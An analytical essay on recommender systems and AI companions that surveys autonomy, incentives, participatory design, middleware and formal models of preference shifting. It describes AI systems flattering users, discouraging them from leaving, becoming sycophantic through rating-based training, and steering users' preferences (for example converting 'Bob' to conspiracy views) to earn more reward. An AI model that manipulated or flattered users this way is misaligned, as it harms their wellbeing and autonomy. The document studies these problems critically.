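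His appeal to freedom of choice is weaker for a feed than for a cafeteria. The cafeteria has one layout for everyone, and customers can see the cake on the bottom shelf. A recommender system arranges a feed differently for each person, using records of what has held their attention, and users can't choose posts they never see. Controls could restore some of that freedom, but only if they work. Stray and colleagues report that placebo controls, which change nothing, may make users more satisfied. A company that looked only at satisfaction would therefore have a reason to keep controls that a defender of users' judgement would call deceptive.

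### Authenticity

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) asks whether recommenders help or hinder people in being authentic, or true to themselves. Brown focuses on two parts of authenticity. Volitional alignment, an idea from Frankfurt, means acting on the desires one endorses on reflection. Self-understanding means knowing what those desires are, or knowing oneself well enough to form suitable ones. For example, a frustrated lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint lacks volitional alignment. She may need more self-understanding before she can see what is wrong.

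Brown argues that recommenders undermine volitional alignment because they rely on behaviour that is barely a decision. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or been talking to their spouse. Brown also cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who let people set screen-time limits that they could not easily override. The limits cut average screen time by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, and in the final weeks 78% of people still had limits that restricted their use. Many of them evidently wanted protection from their own later choices.

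But recommenders can also improve self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued that people should not let algorithms make up their minds for them. Brown replies that the recommendations only prompted a question, which House answered for herself.

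People can also draw the wrong conclusion from their feeds. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives, but the posts were selected mainly because of her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to include an explanation of "users like you" when they use the phrase to describe who enjoyed something. An accurate explanation would have helped Farah, though engineers find it hard to produce one for a complex model. It would still not show whether a user already had an interest or developed it because of the feed.

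Giving users more control may make such discoveries rarer. If House had received only the music she asked for, she would probably never have seen the playlist that made her think. Brown suggests that a recommender could show users a description of the pattern it has found and let them choose whether to get more of the same. This would preserve some of the surprise, but a message about someone's apparent sexuality could reveal it to anyone who saw the screen.

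### Lasting relationships with an AI

Some people become attached to an AI assistant, though few feel close to a feed. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other. Much alignment research assumes that people's goals are fixed and that their feedback shows whether a system is meeting them. But in a close relationship with an AI system, both the user's goals and their judgement of its answers may change.

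According to Kirk and colleagues, the user's perception of a relationship is what matters, whether or not the AI system feels anything. People are more likely to perceive a relationship when a system adapts to them, remembers earlier conversations and becomes hard to replace. Users may become more dependent on systems that also carry out tasks for them.

The main danger that Kirk and colleagues describe is "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to clean up more mess. In social reward hacking, an AI uses emotional or relational cues to get longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. Flattery is one example, and experiments in the 1990s found that people prefer computers that flatter them. Another is discouraging people from leaving,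 as some Replika companions did when users wanted to delete the app. These behaviours can emerge from training without anyone intending them, which makes them harder to guard against than deliberate scams.

Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas for people in such relationships and connect each to a need in self-determination theory. This psychological theory, associated with Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, holds that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness to do well.

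- **Present and future selves (competence).** An assistant that does a task at once may cost the user a skill, as Denton and colleagues also warn. Making help slightly harder to get could preserve it, at the price of some annoyance.
- **Self and system (autonomy).** People accept advice more readily from those they feel close to. The closer the relationship, the harder it is to tell whether a new preference is the user's own.
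- **AI and human relationships (relatedness).** Time with a companion may come at the expense of human company. Lonely people tend to become more attached, so they may come to rely on the companion more as they see other people less.

The lonely man faces all of these dilemmas at once. The theory describes what he may be losing, but not how to weigh company tonight against a weaker friendship next year. Much of the evidence that Kirk and colleagues draw on also comes from single sessions, which cannot show how a relationship develops. Researchers have since, however, looked for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with Claude.

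### When open influence leaves people worse off

The main objection to putting the method of influence first is that an open influence can still leave users worse off. A video app could tell its users plainly that it starts the next episode before they have decided to watch it, and that most people stay up later as a result. Some users would understand this, leave the feature on and lose an hour of sleep every night. The app would still pass if the only test were whether its influence is open.

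One reply is that autonomy is part of wellbeing. Self-determination theory treats it as one of three needs, so a system that respects people's choices but leaves them isolated or less capable has still failed them. A designer would then have reason to worry about the tired viewers, but other benefits could also outweigh autonomy. If the companion secretly became dull at eleven every night, and the lonely man slept better and saw more of his friends, those gains might matter more than the autonomy he lost.

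Another reply is that autonomy limits how designers may pursue wellbeing. They may try to improve people's lives only in ways that people could know about and refuse. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better, and feels even more strongly about choosing his own career. This limit forbids the secretly dull companion, however well it works, unless the man had asked for it in advance. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what they want a system to encourage, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

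Few philosophers would make the limit absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend's action seems right on balance, though honest help would have been better. A company could abuse such exceptions, and Susser and colleagues see no reason to assume that online manipulators have their users' interests at heart.

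Both replies treat manipulation as a threat to autonomy, but Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, deny that manipulation always reduces autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that reminds people of their goals and prompts them to question social expectations. One user stops seeing several old friends to train for a triathlon, and comes to endorse everything she does. Klenk and Hancock think she is autonomous and yet seems manipulated. The example is not very convincing, because the app works largely by giving her reasons to consider, which on Klenk's own definition counts against calling it manipulation. Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend that researchers test whether a technology reduces autonomy before assuming that it does.

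Researchers have tried to express limits on influence mathematically. But a limit on manipulation, like a rule against false news, would allow many different feeds, and someone would still have to choose among them.

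## The view that the problem lies in who decides

The company that runs a feed or an assistant currently chooses the system's objective. Some people think this is the main problem, because a company that earns money from use will eventually drop any objective that reduces use. They treat the software as part of a socio-technical system, which also includes its users, the company that runs it, and the rules and incentives around it.

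### From revenue to weights

Edelman and colleagues describe how information about users is lost as it passes from recommender to company to market. For example, a person's wish for meaningful connection is reduced to engagement in the recommender, daily active users in the company's reports, and quarterly revenue in the market.

Investors judge the company by its revenue, so executives watch the metrics that predict revenue, such as daily users and time spent. They give their teams targets for those metrics, and the teams choose model weights to meet them. An engineer may know that a high reply weight draws people into quarrels but be unable to lower it without missing a target. LinkedIn's use of time spent to judge its new ranking model fits this account, though outsiders seldom see the targets companies set for their staff.

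Suppose an app has 10 million daily users, shows each of them one advertisement a minute and earns half a cent per advertisement. A change that leaves people happier but cuts average daily use from 40 minutes to 36 would cost the company $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. The company might accept that loss after a scandal. But its accounts would not include the users' gain, and a later team could recover the money by raising a weight in the ranking formula.

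If the app charged $10 a month instead, shorter visits would not reduce its revenue unless people cancelled. Substack, where readers pay writers by subscription, says in *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026) that it built its feed to lead people to work they will pay for, not to maximise scrolling. It credits its app with nearly 800,000 paid subscriptions in six months.

Charging a subscription gives a company less reason to take up people's time, since it earns as much from those who rarely use the product, as a gym does from members who never come. But the company still has a reason to keep people dependent. A companion app with a monthly fee earns more from a lonely man who stays lonely than from one who makes friends and cancels.

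Stray and colleagues observe that platforms mostly fix problems one at a time, after somebody inside notices them. This favours the designers' moral views and makes problems that affect the designers and their friends more likely to be fixed. Profit is only part of the argument, because a charity with the same staff would have the same blind spots.

### When a feed suits each user and harms them all

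Suppose 1,000 people in a town each choose between a feed with local news and a more entertaining one. The entertaining feed is worth 3 points more to whoever reads it. But each reader of local news makes the council a little more careful, which is worth 0.01 points to every resident. Anyone who switches to the entertaining feed gains 3 points and loses 0.01, so everyone switches. Each person then gains 3 points from the feed but loses 10 because the council is less careful, which leaves them 7 points worse off than if everyone had kept the local news.

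A recommender that perfectly served each resident's preferences about their own feed would produce the worse result, even if the residents had reflected on those preferences. The residents might still vote for a rule that gave everyone local news. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a daily vote on a feed's temporary priorities, with a boost for local news as its example. People already have preferences about one another's feeds, as Stray and colleagues note, and act on them when they flag a post as misinformation.

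Users also disagree about what a good feed is. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026), written by a peacebuilder, points out that people in Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi are divided over different things, so the posts that help people understand each other will differ from city to city. It concludes that no central authority can define good conversation for everyone.

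### Participatory design

Value-sensitive design means working out which human values a product affects and planning for them from the start. *Project HERMES* describes how KInIT, a Slovak research institute, applied it to recommenders. The team listed every group a system might affect, then sorted them by how much they had at stake and how much influence they had. In its workshops, the team gave priority to groups with a lot at stake and little influence.

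Participants rated 31 values on a five-point scale, which produced a top ten for each group, and then discussed scenarios in which values conflicted. Finally, the team turned values into norms, norms into design requirements, and requirements into technical solutions. For example, the value of autonomy might lead to the norm that people should know why they see a post. The requirement would be an explanation beside each post, and the solution would be software that produces it.

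Business participants stressed the organisation's goals and efficiency, outsiders stressed wellbeing and effects on society, and developers preferred values they could put into practice, such as accuracy. The workshops reveal these conflicts, but the company can still resolve them in its own favour.

Giving participants votes makes that harder. Stray and colleagues describe a volunteer food-delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff designed its matching system together. A model of each person's priorities ranked the options, and the rankings were combined by Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher it is ranked. With three charities that could receive a donation, for example, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none.

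| Voter's model | Nearby charity | Charity at middle distance | Distant, poorer charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Donor | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Recipient | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff member | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The middle charity wins, although only the donor put it first. The real system distributed food better than the old one, and people thought it was fairer. But a non-profit service gives up little by letting others choose its trade-offs, while a platform might give up $73 million a year.

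### Citizen panels

A platform with a billion users could recruit a panel at random and let it set the ranking weights. In the earlier example, a political insult outranked a friend's holiday photo when the reply weight was above 6.6. Suppose five panel members propose reply weights of 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10. The median is 5, which puts the photo first. If the last member had proposed 1,000 instead of 10, the average would have risen from 5.8 to 203.8, but the median would still be 5. Using the median therefore gives members little reason to exaggerate.

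Critics doubt that ordinary people have the expertise to decide how a recommender ranks posts. Few could predict the effect of changing one of the many weights in X's formula. A panel of ordinary people could instead compare sample feeds, or set goals and leave engineers to find weights that meet them. These approaches are more realistic, but they return some of the power to the engineers.

Panels could also write principles for assistants. One such exercise, collective constitutional AI, produced statements like "The AI should be fun", which Edelman and colleagues complain are too vague to apply. Even a sensible principle can leave it unclear what the assistant should do. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions.

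A panel can acquire expertise more easily than legitimacy. A few hundred people can hardly represent users in a hundred countries, and a minority could lose every vote. Defenders of panels can reply that the engineers who now set the weights represent users even less. That is a good reply if the panel's decisions bind the company, but otherwise the panel may only make the company's own decisions look more respectable.

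Some online communities already make decisions collectively. Blacksky, a community-run service that works with the social network Bluesky, uses Pol.is for this, according to Techdirt. Pol.is collects people's statements and maps where they agree and disagree. According to a reply on New_ Public, Blacksky's "two million users" are subscribers to its feeds and moderation service, so the figure does not measure how many people take part in decisions.

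### A choice of ranking services

Disagreement would matter less if people could choose who ranks the posts they see. Meta's "Your Algorithm" feature lets people opt in or out of topics (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*), but Meta still does the ranking. With middleware, an outside provider's software takes over a job such as ranking or moderation, so a civil rights organisation could offer one feed and a news publisher another.

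*Alexandria* (2025) presents a browser extension that re-ranks a user's X feed by values the user picks from a library and weights with sliders. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), the sliders run from −1 (see less of a value) to 1 (see more of it). Extensions like these can reorder only the posts the platform has already selected.

Bluesky goes further by letting anyone build a feed from the network's public posts. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to an outside service, which returns a ranked list of posts, as *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains. Bluesky introduced these feeds in May 2023, and *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) counted 40,398 of them by April 2024.

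Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them. Most of the interviewees' feeds simply collect posts that contain chosen words. Because pins and views are private, the researchers used likes to estimate how many people subscribe to a feed. About 39,000 feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

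A few outside services are much larger. MySky, which Jonathan Stray and the researcher Renée DiResta launched, has over 60,000 daily users, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. It scores posts for predicted engagement and for "constructiveness", which rises with signs of reasoning, curiosity and respect, and falls with scapegoating and moral outrage. The two scores count equally by default, but users can change the balance. The founders say in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) that they have not found the correct values for an algorithm.

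Bluesky still has a lot of power over these services. In 2024 its servers held 98.9% of users' data. Its official Discover feed learns from clicks and views, which outside developers could not see for a long time, though Bluesky has begun to share such data with them. Bluesky also controls the menus where newcomers might find other feeds. One creator told Zhou and colleagues that new accounts see the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English and many about the United States.

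### Defaults and competition

The most common objection to middleware is that few people will use it. Bluesky promotes "algorithmic choice", but *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network, found that only 139,000 of its 5 million users had liked any custom feed. *Serving the For You feed*, by the feed's anonymous developer, reports that about 72,000 people a day load For You, one of the most successful outside feeds. Roughly a million people like something on Bluesky each day, and The Desk's *Bluesky experiences cooling period after catering to progressive viewpoints* (2026) puts daily users at about 3 million, so For You reaches between about 2% and 7% of active users, depending on which count is used.

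Low use may partly reflect poor design. A Dutch court found that Meta's option for a feed without profiling broke EU rules, as DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports. In a 2024 YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling people by default and 9% did not, according to People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*. However, campaigners commissioned the survey, and supporting a change in a survey is easier than giving up a familiar feed.

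Another reply is to change the default. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports on a campaign to turn recommendation feeds off unless people ask for them. If most people keep whatever they are given, who sets the default matters a great deal. A panel could set it for everyone, and middleware could serve those who disagree.

Competition may also reward the most compelling feed, whoever makes it. By September 2026, For You had become the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. It is personalised much as commercial feeds are, showing users what else was liked by people who liked the same posts as them. Zhou and colleagues think the most popular feeds are reproducing the centralised model that middleware was supposed to replace.

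But For You's developer, known as Spacecowboy, earns nothing from people using it. Spacecowboy runs it on a gaming PC in a living room for about $30 a month and turns down donations. When Spacecowboy tested a change to the feed for over a month, the reported results were 5.2% fewer presses of "show less" and 5.7% more of "show more". Those presses are a better guide to what people want than time spent is, though they don't measure wellbeing.

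Hobbyists may not be able to sustain a whole market. Running MySky's full system costs thousands of dollars a month. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds told Zhou and colleagues that donations no longer cover its server costs. Another tool, Graze, has opened an advertising marketplace, through which one large news feed earned $2,000 to $3,000 in a year. If outside services come to depend on advertising, they will have the same reason as the platforms to maximise use.

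Even a healthy market would not help the town with the local news, because each resident could still gain 3 points by switching to a more entertaining feed. A rule binding everyone would solve that problem, but only by removing the choice that makes middleware attractive to people who disagree.

### Full-stack alignment

Edelman and colleagues use "full-stack alignment" to mean aligning both AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies, markets and regulators, with what people value. They argue that this requires "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. Such a model should be able to distinguish a value from a habit or an addiction, which revealed preferences cannot do, and preserve that distinction when the information is passed on to executives or regulators.

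Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed. In an interview with a language model, participants describe what they would pay attention to in choosing a response to a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" went on to mention chances for her to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. These judgements form a graph, from which software picks out the values the group considers wisest.

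In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence about legitimacy, though it doesn't show that an assistant trained on the result would treat people better. The method filters out ideological slogans and anything people value only as a means to something else. A believer might object that obeying scripture is the value itself, and that the interview replaced it with one that secular people find easier to accept.

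A company could still ignore what it learned from a thick model, so Edelman and colleagues also propose changing how companies earn money. An intermediary would bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay providers for how much they improved those users' lives, judged by the users' own values. A companion app might then earn more when the lonely man saw his friends, even if he used the app less. The proposal addresses the first step of the business argument, but Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Providers would also have a financial reason to game the measure, and the intermediary would need income that did not depend on reporting good results.

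## Whose preferences count when a system can change them

If an intermediary paid a companion app for improving the lonely man's life, as judged by his own values, the app could also earn more by changing those values. Persuading him that he had never much liked company might cost less than helping him make friends. The other proposals so far share this weakness because they all rely at some point on people's choices, reflections, survey answers, consent or votes, and a system that people use every day can affect all of these.

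Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. It is already unclear which request the assistant should follow. But suppose its developer had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries had turned out to satisfy her more than encouraging healthy habits. Alice now eats fast food without guilt and approves of how the assistant has treated her, though this would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

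### A model of a person who changes

Engineers often describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A single, fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each condition the person might be in. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

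- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- *Θ*, the person's possible "cognitive states", which include preferences, beliefs and moods;
- *A*, the actions open to the system;
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a*, taken in world state *s* with the person in cognitive state *θ*, leads to *s*′ and *θ*′;
- *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that the person in cognitive state *θ* would give that step.

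The system's actions can change the person as well as the world. A designer can score any step by the preferences of any version of the person, for example by working out what Alice a year ago would have thought of her eating fast food today.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues measure a policy's influence against how the person would have developed if the system had done nothing at every step. A policy *π* influences the person if

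*P*(*θ*₀, *θ*₁, *θ*₂, … | *π*) ≠ *P*(*θ*₀, *θ*₁, *θ*₂, … | inaction)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect. For example, if a system is rewarded for acting at random, and random actions happen to change people, its objective creates an influence incentive even though the system gains nothing by changing them.

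Sometimes one policy is best according to every self a user could become, so it hardly matters which self's scores the system uses. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best according to all of those selves.

### Converting Bob

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, his recommender can either show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. Doing nothing leaves him as he was, or turns him back if he has already become a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates these actions very differently depending on whether he is a conspiracy theorist at the time.

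| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

A designer could add up these ratings in several ways. Real-time reward rates each step by the preferences Bob has when it happens, so the original Bob rates the item that converts him. Initial reward rates every step by the original Bob's preferences. Final reward rates every step by the preferences Bob has after the last one. The table compares always doing nothing with always showing conspiracy content. No mixture of the two scores higher than the better of them at any of these lengths.

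| Steps | Real-time: nothing | Real-time: convert | Initial: nothing | Initial: convert | Final: nothing | Final: convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | −200 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | −300 | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the recommender scores 110 points less for the first conspiracy item than it would for doing nothing, and 90 points more for each later item. It is 20 points behind after two steps and 70 ahead after three. Under final reward, converting Bob scores higher than doing nothing from the first step, because the converted Bob also rates the item that converted him and gives it 100.

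Real-time, final and initial reward each resemble how some existing systems are trained. A recommender that maximises total engagement over many visits uses something close to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training an assistant on ratings is closer to final reward, because the rater judges an answer after reading it, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain sycophancy. A developer who learns someone's preferences once and then trains a system to satisfy them uses initial reward. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions about how companies train their systems.

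Initial reward gives the answer most people would want for Bob, but only because the designer learned his preferences before his conversion. If the designer had learned them afterwards, the best policy would be to keep him converted, and to convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot trained on a new patient's preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Relearning the preferences every few months may not help, because a locked-in patient may give the same answers.

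The preferences people had before the influence may not always be the ones that should count. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has some energy, she rates nudges at 100 and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people who side with the original Bob will side with the energetic Diana. An objective that uses only the ratings has to treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

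One difference is that Bob's new opinions are presumably false. A designer could score each step as Bob would if he had accurate beliefs, which is close to the view that considered preferences should count. But this doesn't settle Diana's case, since she knows what exercise is like and doesn't want to be bothered.

### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

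| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Rewards turning people into selves who give higher ratings |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores the objections of every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Locks in early preferences and can leave the later person miserable |
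| Natural-shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | May permit little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Can still reward influence, and makes the system less capable |
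| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose that self, and serving it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | A single objecting self can rule out everything but inaction |

An example adapted from Parfit shows how satisfying a person's preferences can change them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and rates every further step at −10. Under initial reward, the assistant would keep him writing indefinitely because his original self would have approved. Natural-shifts reward gives the same result, since without the assistant Derek would still have wanted to be a poet. Anyone who protects Bob by giving his original self complete authority must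 also accept this outcome for Derek.

A system that maximizes real-time reward would leave Derek alone, but it can also act against a preference that all of a person's selves share. Suppose a person's original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences the person, which neither self wants, because the changed self rates both options higher.

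Two people can use a ten-point scale differently, and so can one person before and after a large change. A defender of real-time reward who says that the changed self is happier may be right, but is assuming that 20 points from one self mean more than 5 from another. Bob cannot protect himself by rating his conversion at −1,000, because the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response.

ParetoUD avoids comparing ratings between selves. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy passes only if its expected total is at least as high as inaction's by the ratings of every self the person could become:

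*EU*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*π*) ≥ *EU*<sub>*θ*</sub>(inaction) for every *θ* in *Θ*

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. The rule permits influence that every self would welcome, which might include a good tutor's. But original Bob rates conspiracy content below inaction, so any policy that ever shows it to him fails, and the recommender can only do nothing. Tired Diana's preferences rule out her trainer's nudges in the same way.

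The requirement is stricter than it first appears because *Θ* includes selves that the system could create but never would. If the recommender could also show gardening videos, and the converted Bob would think them worse than nothing, his preference would rule them out for the original Bob even if the conversion never happened. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction meets the requirement, it may be worth asking whether anyone should build the system. That advice is reasonable for a conspiracy feed, but the same standard would also rule out many personal trainers.

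### Why the planning horizon doesn't solve it

The horizon is the number of steps over which a system adds up its reward. Some researchers recommend keeping it short, and with real-time reward, a recommender that planned only one or two steps ahead would leave Bob alone. But a short horizon can also favor clickbait. Suppose a reader gets 5 points from honest news and 8 from clickbait, but after clickbait trusts the feed less and gets only 2 from each later item. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait gives a total of 12 and honest news throughout gives 15, so a system that looks three steps ahead does better by not starting with clickbait.

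Besides making slower manipulation possible, a longer horizon gives the system more time to make up for the reward it loses by changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove that this can make influence the best policy in a class of cases where the person has two possible selves and cannot change back. Under real-time reward, this happens once the horizon is long enough, provided the changed self's long-run average reward is higher than any the original self could have, because the reward lost in making the change is fixed while the gain grows with every step.

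Influence can also be the better policy only at intermediate horizons. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence earns more in total than inaction only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

Engineers may also misjudge how far ahead the system they have designed will plan. If a recommender picks each video to maximise watch time for the whole session, the score for each pick depends on everything the user watches afterwards, even though the system seems to look only one choice ahead. After repeated rounds of use and retraining, it may behave much like a system that plans for the long term.

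These results concern the best possible policy for each objective. Whether commercial recommenders have learned harmful long-term influence is an empirical question.

### Penalising shifts in simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a partial remedy on simulated users. Researchers know a simulated user's preferences exactly but can't observe a real person's directly.

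The simulation represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users valued items that pointed the same way, and their preferences drifted over time towards ones the feed could satisfy more easily. Users with preferences around 80 and 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' preferences there.

The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 short histories of what users saw and chose. It learned to infer users' preferences at each step and could then forecast how those preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had yet used. To approximate how users would change without a recommender, the researchers used "natural" preferences, the ones users would develop if the feed showed items at random.

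They then trained recommenders either on engagement alone or on the sum of three scores, which rated the chosen items by the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The last two scores penalize a recommender for shifting people away from their initial and natural preferences. The table gives totals for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Preferences used to value the user's choices | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
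|---|---|---|---|
| Current (shifted by the recommender) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but users were choosing items that had slightly negative value by their original preferences. With the penalty, that value became positive and engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though most companies would disagree.

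A company could not safely train on real users in this way, so the researchers also trained a penalised recommender entirely on the neural network's forecasts. It did almost as well when tested on the simulated users, with a sum of 15.52. But the forecasts overestimated the sum for an unpenalised recommender trained in the same way, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. They still ranked the penalised recommender higher, which may be enough for choosing between versions but would be a poor basis for declaring one safe.

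The penalised recommender's high total scores are weak evidence that it was better for its users, because the researchers trained it on the same scores they used to judge it. They also built the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting people's preferences. Real people's preferences change for many reasons besides their feed, and the method assumes that engineers know how preferences lead to choices. A random feed is also an odd model of how preferences develop naturally, since nobody forms their tastes by reading posts at random.

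### Changes that people want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that the penalty for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences also discourages changes people welcome. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a cooking feed that made this happen would be penalized. They argue that only meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

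Besides the second-order desires Frankfurt described, people have preferences about how they themselves change. Someone might be glad to revise their politics after reading and arguing, but object if they reached the same opinions because a feed had hidden the alternatives. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 model cannot represent such preferences directly, because its reward functions rate the system's actions and not the change from one self to another.

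Ashton and Franklin propose asking users for consent. If a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could ask them before showing the recommendation, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. Like Brown, they would also let users see and correct what the system has inferred about their tastes.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could get around this protection by changing the meta-preferences first. Alice's assistant did this when it reassured her until she no longer wished to be healthy, after which she would have agreed to anything on the menu. Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how easily a system could shift them. The proposal also requires forecasts for individual recommendations, which is much harder than ranking whole recommenders in a simulation.

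### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the idea that AI systems will inevitably change what people want. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, so in practice it would often recommend inaction. They would instead let a system improve people's lives as best it can, within limits on how it may change people.

One of these limits is an influence budget. Let *Δ*<sub>*t*</sub> be the distance, at step *t*, between the preferences a person would have on average with the system and those they would have under a baseline. The system must satisfy two conditions:

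*Δ*₀ + *Δ*₁ + … + *Δ*<sub>*T*</sub> ≤ *B*

*Δ*<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ *δ*<sub>max</sub> at every step

Suppose a user's interest in politics would stay at 20 out of 100 without a feed, but the feed raises it to 22, 24, 26 and 26 over four weeks. The weekly gaps are 2, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 18. With a budget of 20 for the total and a cap of 5 for any one week, the feed stays within its budget but exceeds the cap in the third and fourth weeks.

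The sum counts a gap once for every week it lasts, so a lasting change of 2 points uses 104 points of budget in a year, more than a 50-point change that lasts two weeks. This may be sensible, since a lasting change matters more. More seriously, Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap, so a feed could open the full gap in its first week. To limit speed, they would need to cap the change in the gap from one week to the next. And because the distance compares averages, a feed that was equally likely to push someone left or right could appear to have no influence.

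A budget also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and a pupil's new love of mathematics might use the same amount of the budget. Kanwal and Tran deal with this partly by varying the baseline, so that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor instead of no tutor. They accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

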